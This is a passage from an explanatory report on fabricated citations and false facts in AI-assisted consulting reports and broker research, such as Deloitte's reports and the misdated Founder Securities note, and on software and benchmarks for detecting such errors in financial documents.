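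Misattributed citations were more common. In one report the authors gave China 13 million public charging points and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure is 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the 13 million is a number of electric cars, which would make this the same kind of mistake as reading the wrong row of an income statement. Elsewhere a footnote for a PwC survey of chief executives led to a news article that never mentioned the survey. (GPTZero gives the survey figure as 73%, and Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, gives what seems to be the same figure as 70%.)

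One report described "Citizen Pulse" as a PwC system for analysing what citizens think of public services, and listed the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. None of the cited pages mentions it. PwC Australia ran surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023, so GPTZero went a little too far in concluding that PwC appeared to have hallucinated an entire product. The claim that four governments use the system remains unsupported.

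Of the three firms in GPTZero's series, only PwC's published reply promised corrections but not a withdrawal. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC told the *Financial Times*, which had verified the findings, that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

These reports also contain a duplicated paragraph, a missing reference and misspelled words, which even GPTZero attributes to people rather than AI. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* questions whether AI is really the problem. Someone certainly used AI at some point, since a web address in one footnote still carried a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. But the tag shows only how someone found that one source, and the author could still have read it.

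### How far to trust GPTZero

GPTZero benefits commercially when it finds false references in famous firms' reports, and it advertises its software at the end of its investigations. To find them, it uses a program that collects public reports from large consulting firms and passes them to the company's Hallucination Check, which searches the open web and academic databases for each cited work. An employee then reviews the results. For KPMG and PwC, GPTZero published its verdicts on individual references alongside the closest real sources, so readers can check and dispute them.

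The human review is essential because the software's accuracy figure does not account for false alarms. Fortune (2026) reports GPTZero's claim that its tool is more than 99% accurate. GPTZero explains that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but also flags genuine ones that it cannot find online. Suppose it scans 1,000 references, of which 100 are false, and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 genuine ones (an illustrative rate, since GPTZero gives no figure). It would catch 99 false references and raise 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. Consulting reports probably produce more false alarms, because their references are short and often cite web pages that later move.

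GPTZero has also changed what it counts. Its later investigations exclude dead links, which is reasonable because people cause them too. But for four of the eight false references it displayed from EY's report, the evidence is little more than a link to an error page, and GPTZero concedes that one of those articles may once have existed. By the later standard, EY's total could be lower than 16, though the invented McKinsey report and the contradictory $200 billion figures would remain.

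GPTZero's estimates of how much text a model wrote are weaker evidence than its work on references. It gives an 84% chance that a model wrote all of PwC's report on public services, but readers cannot check that estimate the way they can check whether a cited journal article exists. Critics have often faulted such detectors for labelling human writing as AI-written.

Outside confirmation is strongest for Deloitte. An academic and two news organisations published the first findings, the supposed authors denied writing the works, and the firm admitted errors. The *Financial Times* checked the findings on KPMG and PwC. EY's withdrawal suggests that the faults were serious, but it doesn't confirm exactly how many there were.

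These cases do not show how common the problem is, because GPTZero scans many reports and publishes the bad ones without saying how many it found to be clean. Each of the four firms failed to catch such errors at least once, and other firms have the same difficulty. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports that the consulting firm was accused of publishing as many as 15 invented citations and case studies.

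### Were Deloitte's findings unaffected?

Deloitte gave nearly the same answer in both countries. According to a note in the revised Australian report, the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). DEWR agreed that the recommendations had not changed. But recommendations can stay the same after the evidence for them is removed, so the lack of change doesn't show that they are still supported.

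Deloitte's position has some merit. Its staff interviewed officials and examined the department's systems, and a false footnote about regulatory theory does not change what they found. Even Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agree with much other evidence.

DEWR's *Statement of Assurance*, a companion document that Deloitte wrote, nevertheless lists academic literature among the sources the review relied on, and the first example in the footnote is the non-existent book attributed to Crawford. In a letter written after a meeting on 5 September 2025, DEWR also warned Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

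In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte proposed replacements for the invented citations. For all six passages that had cited the invented book attributed to Crawford, it offered a single book chapter that she wrote with two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. For the invented article attributed to Adams, on lessons from social security, it offered a real article by her about the structure of Australia's information commissioner and a general article on regulation. An author who had drawn a point from a source could name that source, so it seems more likely that the report's writers wrote the sentences first and attached the references afterwards, or had a model attach them. Rudge called his colleagues' work "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read.

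If so, Deloitte may be right that its conclusions never depended on these works, but that would mean the footnotes gave readers a false idea of how much research supported the conclusions. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) makes the harsher objection that nobody can trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". Deloitte disclosed that it used a model for part of the report, but this does not prove that the model did the core analysis.

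The defence that the findings were unaffected is weaker in Canada. According to Paoli's account of the investigation there, Deloitte used made-up papers to draw conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. CTV News identified one as a study of the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas. A staffing plan has to compare such costs, and a comparison based on a nonexistent study must be given a new source or removed. To show that its findings were unaffected, Deloitte could list each claim that cited a false work and the evidence that remains for it, which would be much more useful to the province than a general assurance.

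### What the cases imply about audits

The Australian report, titled an "assurance review", came closest to an audit. It assessed whether a government system complied with the law, but Deloitte gave no opinion on anyone's accounts. The Canadian report was policy advice, and the other reports were marketing. The difference between audits and other work can also be a legal one. Brake (2026) reported that the accounting regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador cannot investigate Deloitte's health plan because a separate consulting entity, Deloitte Inc., produced it.

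Auditing also differs from writing promotional reports. Someone writing a promotional report looks for published sources that illustrate an argument, and few readers will open them. An auditor mostly works from a company's own records, such as invoices, contracts and bank confirmations, and has to keep the evidence on file for reviewers and inspectors. An invented journal article would have little use in an audit. A model could more plausibly harm an audit by misreading a contract or citing a nonexistent paragraph of an accounting standard. Even if somebody knew the rate of false references in marketing reports, they could not infer from it how often models make such errors in audits.

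Germer (2026) nevertheless argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that these failures strengthen concerns about AI in auditing. They do in one respect, because auditors at these firms also depend on colleagues following procedures under time pressure. Deloitte admitted that staff had not followed its review process, and KPMG's guidelines already required people to verify sources, so a written procedure is weak evidence that somebody did the check. The FRC found more direct evidence for concern in 2025, when it reported that the largest UK firms had not formally measured AI's effect on audit quality, though it did not identify actual errors in that finding.

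None of the incidents described here involved an audit file. Outsiders found these errors because the firms or their government clients had put the reports online, where anyone could search for a cited book or ask its supposed author. Audit files are confidential, so if a model invented a reference in one, it would probably be discovered only by the firm itself or through a regulator's inspection or a lawsuit.

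## False facts in broker research and client documents

Brokers send their research to investors and data platforms, so outsiders can check it, unlike audit files, which stay inside the firm. In June 2026 Chinese journalists found that a property note from the broker Founder Securities described a government meeting that had never taken place. Most reporters who covered the story suspected AI. The journalists documented the error well, but nobody has established its cause.

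### The Founder Securities note

Founder published the note, a weekly review of the property market, on 9 June 2026 under the names of two analysts. In the summary, they wrote that a State Council executive meeting (a regular meeting of China's cabinet) had discussed property on 7 June. Ministers had supposedly called for new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes and for a "new model" of property development. Further down, the analysts quoted the meeting's conclusions at length. An investor in property shares would have taken this for two-day-old news of government support.

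21st Century Business Herald (2026), in *错把旧闻当新政！方正证券研报“大乌龙” 敲响AI投研合规警钟*, compared the note with records on the Chinese government's website. It found that the State Council had met on 5 June 2026 but made no decision on property, and that the note's long quotation matched the published conclusions of the meeting of 7 June 2024. Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) reported in *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026) that no executive meeting took place on 7 June 2026.

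| Date | Day | Did the State Council meet? | Did it discuss property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | Friday | Yes | Yes, in the words that Founder's analysts quoted |
| 13 June 2025 | Friday | Yes | Yes |
| 5 June 2026 | Friday | Yes | No |
| 7 June 2026 | Sunday | No | – |

The date fell on a Sunday, which might have made a careful reader suspicious, but a cabinet can meet on a Sunday, so only the official record could confirm whether the date was right. The quotation is genuine and only its year is wrong, as with the 2024 revenue figure in Norwick's income statement. A reviewer who searched online for a sentence from the quotation would have found it on the government's website and might have checked no further.

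The subject was also plausible, because the State Council had discussed property in June 2025 and stressed the importance of the same "new model", as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported. An analyst who remembered the previous two Junes would not have been surprised by a third such meeting.

### How an old text could acquire a new date

When the Herald's reporter searched the web, some self-published accounts were showing the 2024 passage with the year 2026. The error could have travelled from such a page to the note in five steps:

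1. Somebody reposts the 2024 text and dates it 2026.
2. An analyst preparing the weekly note asks an AI tool with web search for the latest property policy.
3. The search finds the repost, which matches the requested date better than the government's own page from 2024 does.
4. The model summarises the repost accurately, including the false year.
5. The analyst copies the summary without opening the government's website.

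The model invents nothing in this sequence. It could even cite its source, and its answer would match the cited page. To catch the mistake, the analyst would have to check the official record.

Industry sources who spoke to Economic Information Daily favoured this explanation. The Herald also reported another, that the model itself put a new date on old text from its training data. That seems a little less likely, because the note quoted a long passage exactly, which is easier to do by copying than from memory. But many websites repeat official Chinese announcements, so a model could have memorised this one.

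The error may also have occurred without a model. An analyst searching by hand could have found the same misdated repost, or found one dated only "7 June" and supplied the wrong year. The misdated pages are weak evidence of the error's source, because the reporter found them after Founder had published its note, and the wrong year on some of them may have come from Founder.

### What nobody has established

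The case that AI was involved therefore rests on the kind of error. Economic Information Daily said the cause was undetermined, but reported a widespread view in the industry that complete text with a wrong date looks like a hallucination. Other outlets were less careful. The headline of Guancha's (观察者网) article, *虚构国务院楼市新政，方正证券AI写研报闹乌龙* (2026), presents as fact that Founder used AI to write the note, but the article offers no evidence of it.

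Some commentators blamed management instead. In China Economic Net's (中国经济网) roundup of the early coverage, *研报闹出"时空穿越"乌龙 中证报：方正证券曝合规漏洞* (2026), Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, argued that Founder may have rewarded analysts for the number of notes they wrote, which left them no time to check basic facts. Founder had a reason to want more notes. Its research commissions from fund managers had fallen for three years, to 174 million yuan in 2025, and it had expanded from 58 analysts to 91 in about a year.

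Founder also had a record of weak control over its research. In 2020 the securities regulator in Hunan found that an analyst had posted a company report in a client chat group without compliance review. In 2024 it ordered the firm to correct several other failings, including leaks of research before publication. These failings did not involve AI and do not show how the wrong date got into the 2026 note. They do make it more plausible that a note could go out unchecked, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence.

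By 17 June the note had disappeared from Wind and iFinD, two Chinese financial data platforms, and Founder had not answered the Herald's questions. Neither Founder nor a regulator appears to have published a finding on the note since.

The closest thing to an official statement came in October, when the Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, sent brokers its annual report on the research business. The report criticised some analysts for publicly using false, unverified AI-generated content, according to *个别分析师发表片面观点！中证协点名研报乱象，杜绝博眼球行为* in Securities Times (证券时报). The association named nobody and its report also covers 2025, so the criticism may concern other incidents.

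### Few confirmed cases

A confirmed case needs a named document and a correction or official finding that ties the error to AI. Deloitte's corrected Australian report comes close, but the firm did not attribute the errors to its model. The Founder note falls further short because the firm has not explained the error. The Securities Association made a finding about AI but did not link it to a specific document.

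A commentary in Securities Times has the same gap. Li (2026), in *【头条评论】AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, wrote that analysts had signed and distributed notes containing policy information and industry data that AI had made up. One of the resulting faults Li listed, misdated policies, sounds very much like Founder's.

The sanctions that Chinese authorities have published against brokers' research staff mostly concern older kinds of misconduct, and no case on Economic Information Daily's list was brought over a false fact from a model. The list includes conflicts of interest, private share tips and leaked opinions, as well as two analysts whom a court sent to prison for taking 180,000 and 50,000 yuan in connection with a report meant to draw attention to a company's shares.

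Confirmed AI errors in company filings, prospectuses and fund documents appear to be very rare, perhaps partly because lawyers, auditors and managers read these documents before publication. But a company can correct a wrong number in a filing without saying whether AI wrote the draft, so confirmed cases would be rare even if such errors were fairly common.

### The survey of finance professionals

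There are few cases to count, so people have turned to surveys. In September 2026 Macabacus, a New York company that sells productivity software to finance teams, published a survey in which 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had. Both figures come from Randall (2026), *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*.

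Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users, but Randall does not say how many replied. If 1% did, the sample was 750 people. Users who had seen AI make a mistake may also have been more likely to reply, and Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, benefits when those teams worry about errors.

Randall paraphrases the question but quotes one of the answers, "probably, but no one noticed". People who chose this answer cannot have had a particular error in mind, because then they would have noticed it. It is unclear how many people chose it, because Randall's figure of 46% "of the 62 percent" could mean 46% of that group or 46 of the 62 percentage points.

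| Answer | If 46% is a share of the 62% | If 46% is a share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably, but no one noticed" | 28.5% | 46% |
| Some firmer form of yes | 33.5% | 16% |
| Confident that no error got through | 38% | 38% |

So between about a sixth and a third of respondents may have known of an actual error. The answers add up to 100% without a "don't know", so someone who had no idea may have chosen "probably".

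Even the firmer answers don't show how many errors occurred. If ten bankers at one firm remember the same wrong figure on a client's slide, they give ten yes answers about one error, while a banker at another firm who has sent out twenty wrong figures gives only one yes. The survey also covers any AI-generated error, so a yes could refer to a badly worded paragraph or an invented revenue figure.

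The survey shows that most respondents, 87% of whom use AI at least weekly for models and presentations, doubt that their colleagues catch every error. The headline, that most finance firms have sent clients an AI error, is wrong on several counts. The respondents were individuals rather than firms, many of them were guessing, and some of the errors may never have reached clients.

### The test that chatbots failed 57% of the time

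In the same month, Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, published a test of 18 models. Saturn asked each model 121 questions five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that an average of 57% of answers failed, excluding one retired model.

These were consumers' questions about subjects such as student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. None required the models to extract a figure from a 10-K or write a research note. The models failed 88% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact amounts, and 46% of the easiest, which needed no calculation.

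An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so one that explained a tax allowance correctly but left out the filing deadline would fail. If Saturn gave each failure a single label, multiplying a fault's share of the failures by 57% gives a rough estimate of how often it occurred among all answers.

| Fault | Share of failures | Rough share of all answers |
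|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way the other categories don't cover | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other faults | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. About one answer in 29 contained an invented rule, the closest equivalent to a fabricated figure. False statements are probably more common than that, because the other faults may include wrong figures and failed calculations, but on this labelling their rate would not exceed about 25%.

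A 3.5% rate of invented rules is still serious for someone deciding when to draw a pension, especially because the chatbots gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones. The test is weaker evidence about professional documents, because an adviser who knows the rules might correct a bad answer before a client sees it. Results also varied considerably by model. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%, while the best, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, failed 39%. Saturn also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI to the advisers whom consumers might consult instead of a chatbot.

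### Why nobody knows how common these errors are

No one can calculate how often AI puts a false fact into a finished financial document, because neither the number of AI-assisted documents nor the number that contain such a fact is available.

The public cases are little help in estimating how many Chinese broker reports contain false facts from AI. According to Securities Times, 98 brokers published 205,503 reports in 2025. Nobody knows how many of them involved AI, because brokers generally had no rules on how analysts should handle AI-supplied material. The table shows how many reports would have contained a false fact from a model under different assumptions, all invented for illustration.

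| Share of reports written with AI | False fact in 0.1% of those | In 1% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 206 | 1,028 |
| 50% | 103 | 1,028 | 5,138 |
| 90% | 185 | 1,850 | 9,248 |

The highest result is 450 times the lowest. A single notorious note from the following year cannot help anyone choose between them.

Journalists could expose the Founder note because it was public and because the government keeps a searchable record of its meetings. Most financial documents are private, hard to check, or both. For example, a bank sends a valuation to one client under a confidentiality agreement, and that client may have hired the bank because it could not do the valuation itself. If Founder's analysts had instead misstated weekly home sales in a small city, very few readers could have spotted the error.

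Even errors that somebody finds often stay private. An analyst can email clients a corrected spreadsheet, and a news service can replace an AI summary on its website within minutes. The Founder note disappeared from two data platforms, and if newspapers had not already written about it, an investor who looked for it later could not have known it contained a mistake.

Some of the public cases may also be false alarms, because readers who expect AI errors may blame a model for an ordinary mistake. The Founder date could be an example. This probably matters less than unreported errors, but it means that the number of known incidents is not a reliable minimum.

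A firm could measure fairly cheaply how often its AI-assisted documents contain false facts. It would have to record which documents involved AI, take a random sample of them and check every fact against the original source. If it checked 300 documents and found no false facts, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its AI-assisted documents contained one that its checkers could detect.

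## Software that checks figures and citations

Checking every fact in 300 documents takes people a long time. Software can do part of that work on every document before publication. The most dependable programs only make direct comparisons, such as checking a figure against a filing. Programs that analyze what a sentence means can find more kinds of error, but they are wrong more often.

### Checks that need no judgment

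Suppose a model writes this about Norwick Tools:

> Norwick's revenue grew by 16.7% to $480 million in 2025, and management expects "higher demand for cordless tools" in 2026 (10-K for 2025).

The revenue figure is right, but growth was 20%. The quoted words appear in the 10-K, where they explain the growth in 2025. The filing contains no forecast for 2026.

| Check | What the software compares | Result | What it can miss |
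|---|---|---|---|
| XBRL match | $480 million with the number tagged as 2025 revenue in dollars | Pass | Any figure without a tag, such as the growth rate |
| Recalculation | 16.7% with (480 − 400) ÷ 400 | Fail | A correct calculation that uses the wrong formula or inputs |
| Citation lookup | "10-K for 2025" with a list of Norwick's filings | Pass | A real document that doesn't support the claim |
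| Quotation search | The quoted words with the text of the 10-K | Pass | Genuine words about another year or subject |

The four checks find the wrong growth rate and miss the false forecast.

Checking figures against XBRL data can catch errors that a text search would miss, such as 2024 revenue presented as 2025 revenue, because the tag on each number gives its period. The main weakness is limited coverage, since US companies tag their financial statements and notes but not the MD&A, and many ratios that analysts use have no tag.

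Code avoids arithmetic errors, but somebody has to choose the formula. The two models that got the Mohawk Commons question wrong multiplied correctly but used the wrong method, so a program that repeated their multiplication would not have caught the error.

A citation lookup tests whether a work exists and whether its details match. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) applied such a test to conference papers and counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. The book that Deloitte attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford would fail that test. KPMG's citation of a JR East press release would pass if its details were right, even though the release doesn't mention AI.

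A quotation search would have shown that the words Deloitte attributed to the judge in *Amato* aren't in the court's order. It wouldn't have flagged the long quotation in the Founder Securities note, which was genuine but two years old.

### Combining tags and formulas

In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) built a program that matches XBRL tags and recalculates figures in one process. One of their questions is about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The program finds two tagged numbers, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. It can also take the formula from the filing, because companies declare in XBRL which items add up to which subtotal. The sum is $62,151 million. To allow for rounding, the program accepts a model's answer only if it is within half a million dollars of that sum.

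The program returns "verified", "violated" or "abstain". It returns "abstain" when it can't find the tagged numbers or can't determine which formula applies. A language model helps interpret the question, but the numbers come from the filing and the formula needs a documented source.

Hall and colleagues tested the program on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it accepted none of the answers known to be wrong. On one set, a language model acting as judge accepted 31 wrong answers from GPT-5.5. The table shows VeriFin's results for GPT-5.5's answers.

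| Question set | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 XBRLFiling questions wrong, so 37 of the program's 40 rejections there were false alarms. When a better model makes fewer errors for the program to catch, a larger share of its warnings are false. Some false alarms occurred because the program mixed up periods. In one case it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with the numbers for fiscal 2026.

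XBRLFiling also suits the program unusually well because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same declared sums that the program uses as formulas. On TAT-DQA, whose questions come from elsewhere, the program gave no verdict on a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers. It accepted no wrong answers partly because it could abstain, while the judge had to decide every case. A firm can expect many abstentions on its own questions.

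The program's explanations can help a model correct itself. When Hall and colleagues only asked Qwen3-30B to try again, it fixed 6.5% of its rejected answers on XBRLFiling. When they also told it what had failed, it fixed 46.3% on the first attempt, though the comparison is rough because the two groups of answers were not identical. In Nandula's experiment, telling models which check they had failed did not reduce the wrong answers that passed. One likely reason is that VeriFin's feedback can identify the filed values that conflict with the answer, so the model doesn't have to find the right column again.

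### Detectors that judge support

An exact comparison cannot establish whether Norwick's management was explaining last year's sales or forecasting next year's. A detector, software that checks whether a source supports a model's answer, attempts to do this. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, compared six kinds of detector on 755 answers to questions about 10-Ks. Human annotators had labelled 513 of the answers as supported and 242 as hallucinated.

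Most of these detectors produce a score, and an answer passes if its score is above a threshold the user chooses. The table gives each detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| Kind of detector | How it works | Given the page | Given the page and extracted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model as judge (Qwen3-235B) | Rates the answer from 1 to 5 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
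| Model trained as a judge (Lynx) | Returns pass or fail | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Inference model (DeBERTa) | Estimates whether the page implies or contradicts the answer | 0.177 | 0.117 |
| Trained classifier (Vectara) | Scores factual consistency from 0 to 1 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Span detector (LettuceDetect) | Marks the words that lack support | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Similarity measure (Qwen embeddings) | Compares the answer's meaning with each line of the page | 0.317 | 0.288 |

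Kumar and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of passed answers that were supported) with recall (the share of supported answers that passed). These look much better, with the Qwen judge at 0.863, but a detector that passed all 755 answers would score 0.809, because two thirds of them were supported. The inference model passed about 98% of the answers and also scored 0.809.

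### How extracted data misled the detectors

The last column of the table shows the results when Kumar and colleagues gave each detector a few facts along with the page. A language model had extracted these facts from the page and written them in a fixed form, such as "Norwick Tools, revenue, $480 million, 2025". Many systems store facts this way in a knowledge graph, a database of companies, figures and the links between them. Nobody had checked the extracted facts by hand, and some were wrong, most often because they gave the wrong period.

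Every detector got worse. The Qwen judge changed its verdict on 113 answers, 93 of them from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges give structured facts more weight than prose, even when the two conflict. If an extracted fact wrongly gave Norwick's 2025 revenue as $400 million, a judge might pass an answer that repeated it, even though the correct figure of $480 million was on the same page.

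The similarity measure lost only 9% of its score and finished first. But it was not especially good to begin with, and it is probably poor at spotting wrong numbers, because sentences like "revenue grew by 16.7%" and "revenue grew by 20%" differ only in the number.

The labels make these scores somewhat uncertain. Annotators could reject an answer because the extracted fact behind it was wrong, and a detector given only the page could not identify that error. Each answer had one annotator, and the annotators were AI researchers and engineers with some finance experience.

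The problem in this result comes from facts that a model extracted and nobody verified, not from structured data in general. Agents in Kim and Huang's test did far better with a structured database than with web search, and VeriFin relies on tags that companies file themselves. Before adding unverified extracted facts to a detector's prompt, a firm should run the detector with and without them on answers the firm has already checked.

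### PHANTOM: a test built from SEC filings

Test sets with long documents are scarce, partly because they take people so long to label (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*). To get around this, Ji, Seyler and colleagues started with short passages and made them longer (*PHANTOM*, 2025).

Ji and colleagues took passages of about 500 tokens from four kinds of filing: 10-Ks, 8-Ks (reports of important events), proxy statements (sent to shareholders before a vote) and summary prospectuses for investment funds. For each question about a passage, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful answer and a hallucinated one. Human experts validated a subset. The researchers then added real filing text around each passage to bring the total to between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens, placing the passage at the beginning, middle or end. Detectors did worse on longer texts,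 but training a small model on similar examples substantially improved its detection.

A flaw in PHANTOM's design is that its hallucinated answers are usually longer than its faithful ones. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, and three quarters of the faithful ones had no more than 55. A rule that rejected every answer longer than 55 words would therefore be right about 75% of the time without checking the answers against a filing. A detector trained on PHANTOM could learn to measure length, which would not help it catch a one-line answer that gives the wrong revenue.

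PHANTOM also has little variety in its hallucinations. It classes 81.3% of them as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and only 0.8% as contradictions. A checking tool could score well overall and still be seriously weak on some other kind of error.

### Which errors detectors miss

To look for such weaknesses, Chen and colleagues took 454 questions and tried to generate nine types of hallucinated answer to each, which gave 4,086 examples. A detector based on a language model gave the right verdict on 80.2% of them. They then rewrote its prompt so that it decided whether an answer was hallucinated before naming the type, which raised the figure to 95.6%.

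| Type of error | Missed by the original detector | Wrong verdicts with the two-stage prompt |
|---|---|---|
| In the style of PHANTOM | 46.8% | Not reported |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% | 5.3% |
| Instruction drift | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Wrong period | 11.1% | 1.3% |
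| Wrong number | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Invented regulation | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The overall score implies that the two-stage prompt misjudged about 11% of the PHANTOM-style examples, which would still make them the hardest type. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only confirmed hallucinations. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the original detector, which catches every wrong period in one table but misses 11.1% of them in another.

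The original detector was better at catching answers that differed slightly from the correct one than answers that differed a lot, the opposite of what most people would expect. A typical wrong-number answer changed only one figure, and the detector caught 93% of those.

Access to the correct answer may explain this. Under the two-stage prompt, the detector judged whether an answer was hallucinated "relative to the question, source context, and correct answer", so it had information that an analyst who needs a detector would not have. If the original detector also had the correct answer, a single changed number would stand out because everything else matched. If it did not, adding the correct answer could account for part of the improvement from 80.2% to 95.6%.

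The test also contained hardly any answers that were meant to be right. A separate verification step confirmed 3,654 of the examples as hallucinations. In the other 431 it could judge, the generator had been asked for a false answer but produced an acceptable one. A detector that flagged everything would have been right 89% of the time on this set, better than the original detector and only about six points below the improved one.

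Chen and colleagues don't report a separate rate of false alarms, but their counts suggest that the two-stage detector wrongly flagged between 18 and 36 of the 431, or 4–8%. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 answers were hallucinated and the detector had the same rates in daily use, it would catch about 48 of them but, at 8%, also flag 76 good answers. It would probably do worse on both counts without the answer key. The 95.6% therefore doesn't estimate how the detector would perform at work, though the ranking of the types may still help show where a detector needs testing.

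### Checking one claim at a time

A single verdict on the sentence about Norwick would not tell an editor which part to fix. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, split each answer into its separate claims, sort the claims into six types and check each type by a different method. Applied to the sample sentence, the method would work roughly like this:

| Claim | Type | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
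| 2025 revenue was $480 million | Numerical | Compare with the table cell | Supported |
| Revenue grew by 16.7% | Comparative | Recalculate from two cells | Contradicted |
| Management expects higher demand in 2026 | Temporal | Compare the period with the text | Contradicted or unverifiable |

The remaining types are attributes of a person or company ("The CFO is Jane Smith", when she is the chief operating officer), references to regulations, and derived measures such as gross margin. For derived measures, the system picks one of 47 stored formulas, finds the inputs in the tables and accepts an answer within 0.5% of its own result. It then rewrites claims that fail and cites the table cell it used.

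Guo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, two older models. It caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated, for an F1 score of 91.4%. But it caught only 71.4% of false numbers that were within 5% of the true one. If a model misstated Norwick's revenue as $470 million, the detector might well miss the error, though comparing the figure with the XBRL tag would reveal it immediately. Guo and colleagues recommend that people check all numerical claims wherever a small error could matter.

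The detector's false alarms mostly involved cautious wording, such as "approximately" or "may", and restated figures. It could flag an answer that correctly gave Norwick's 2024 revenue as $400 million, because the earlier filing lists $410 million.

Removing unsupported claims only slightly increased the share of correct answers. On FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about excerpts from company filings, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinated when it worked step by step, compared with 3.6% with the full FinGround system. The share of correct answers rose from 73.4% to 75.1%. An answer can agree with the passage it cites and still use the wrong year or measure for the question. Part of the fall in hallucinations came from better searching. When GPT-4o used FinGround's search component, its rate dropped to 11.3% before any claims were checked.

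Rewriting a claim can introduce a new error, which Guo and colleagues found in 4.1% of rewritten claims. In one example, the original answer said that a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. The system changed this to 1.2, but the right figure was 1.1. The system can instead remove claims that fail the check, which seems safer for anything a firm will publish.

In a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts asked the system 1,847 questions. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds. They reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of them calculations. The true number may be higher, since analysts could report only the errors they noticed. Guo and colleagues also warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source, which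 may be wrong. If the source were a web page with the wrong date, as may have happened with the Founder note, the claim would pass.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Kalai and colleagues tested the precaution of asking a model the same question again, but this can't catch confident wrong answers. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how common these are on about 6,100 FinQA questions, using three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Each model answered a question once, then up to eight more times. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it.

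Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, and the models differed greatly in how often they were confident. Qwen repeated its answer on 82% of questions, and those answers included about six in ten of its errors, so asking again would have missed most of them. Llama repeated its answer on only 36% of questions, and those answers included about one in seven of its errors. Asking again was the best single way to find Llama's wrong answers, although it required generating eight extra answers per question.

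These rates are slightly low because Wang accepted answers within 2% of the right one and overlooked many scale errors, such as thousands given as millions. The most common confident errors were wrong calculations on the right inputs (38–53%, depending on the model) and wrong choices of input (27–38%). Another 11–12% had the right size but the wrong sign, such as a fall reported as a rise.

### Looking inside the model

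As a model writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. For Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 of them. Wang tested whether these numbers differ between right and wrong answers, using a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal numbers. It works in three steps:

1. Take the lists from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and average them over all the tokens of the answer.
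2. Multiply each of the averaged numbers by its own weight and add up the results.
3. Convert the total into a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the answer is probably wrong.

Wang found the weights using answers already marked right or wrong, then tested the probe on answers about other documents so that it could not benefit from training on the same filing.

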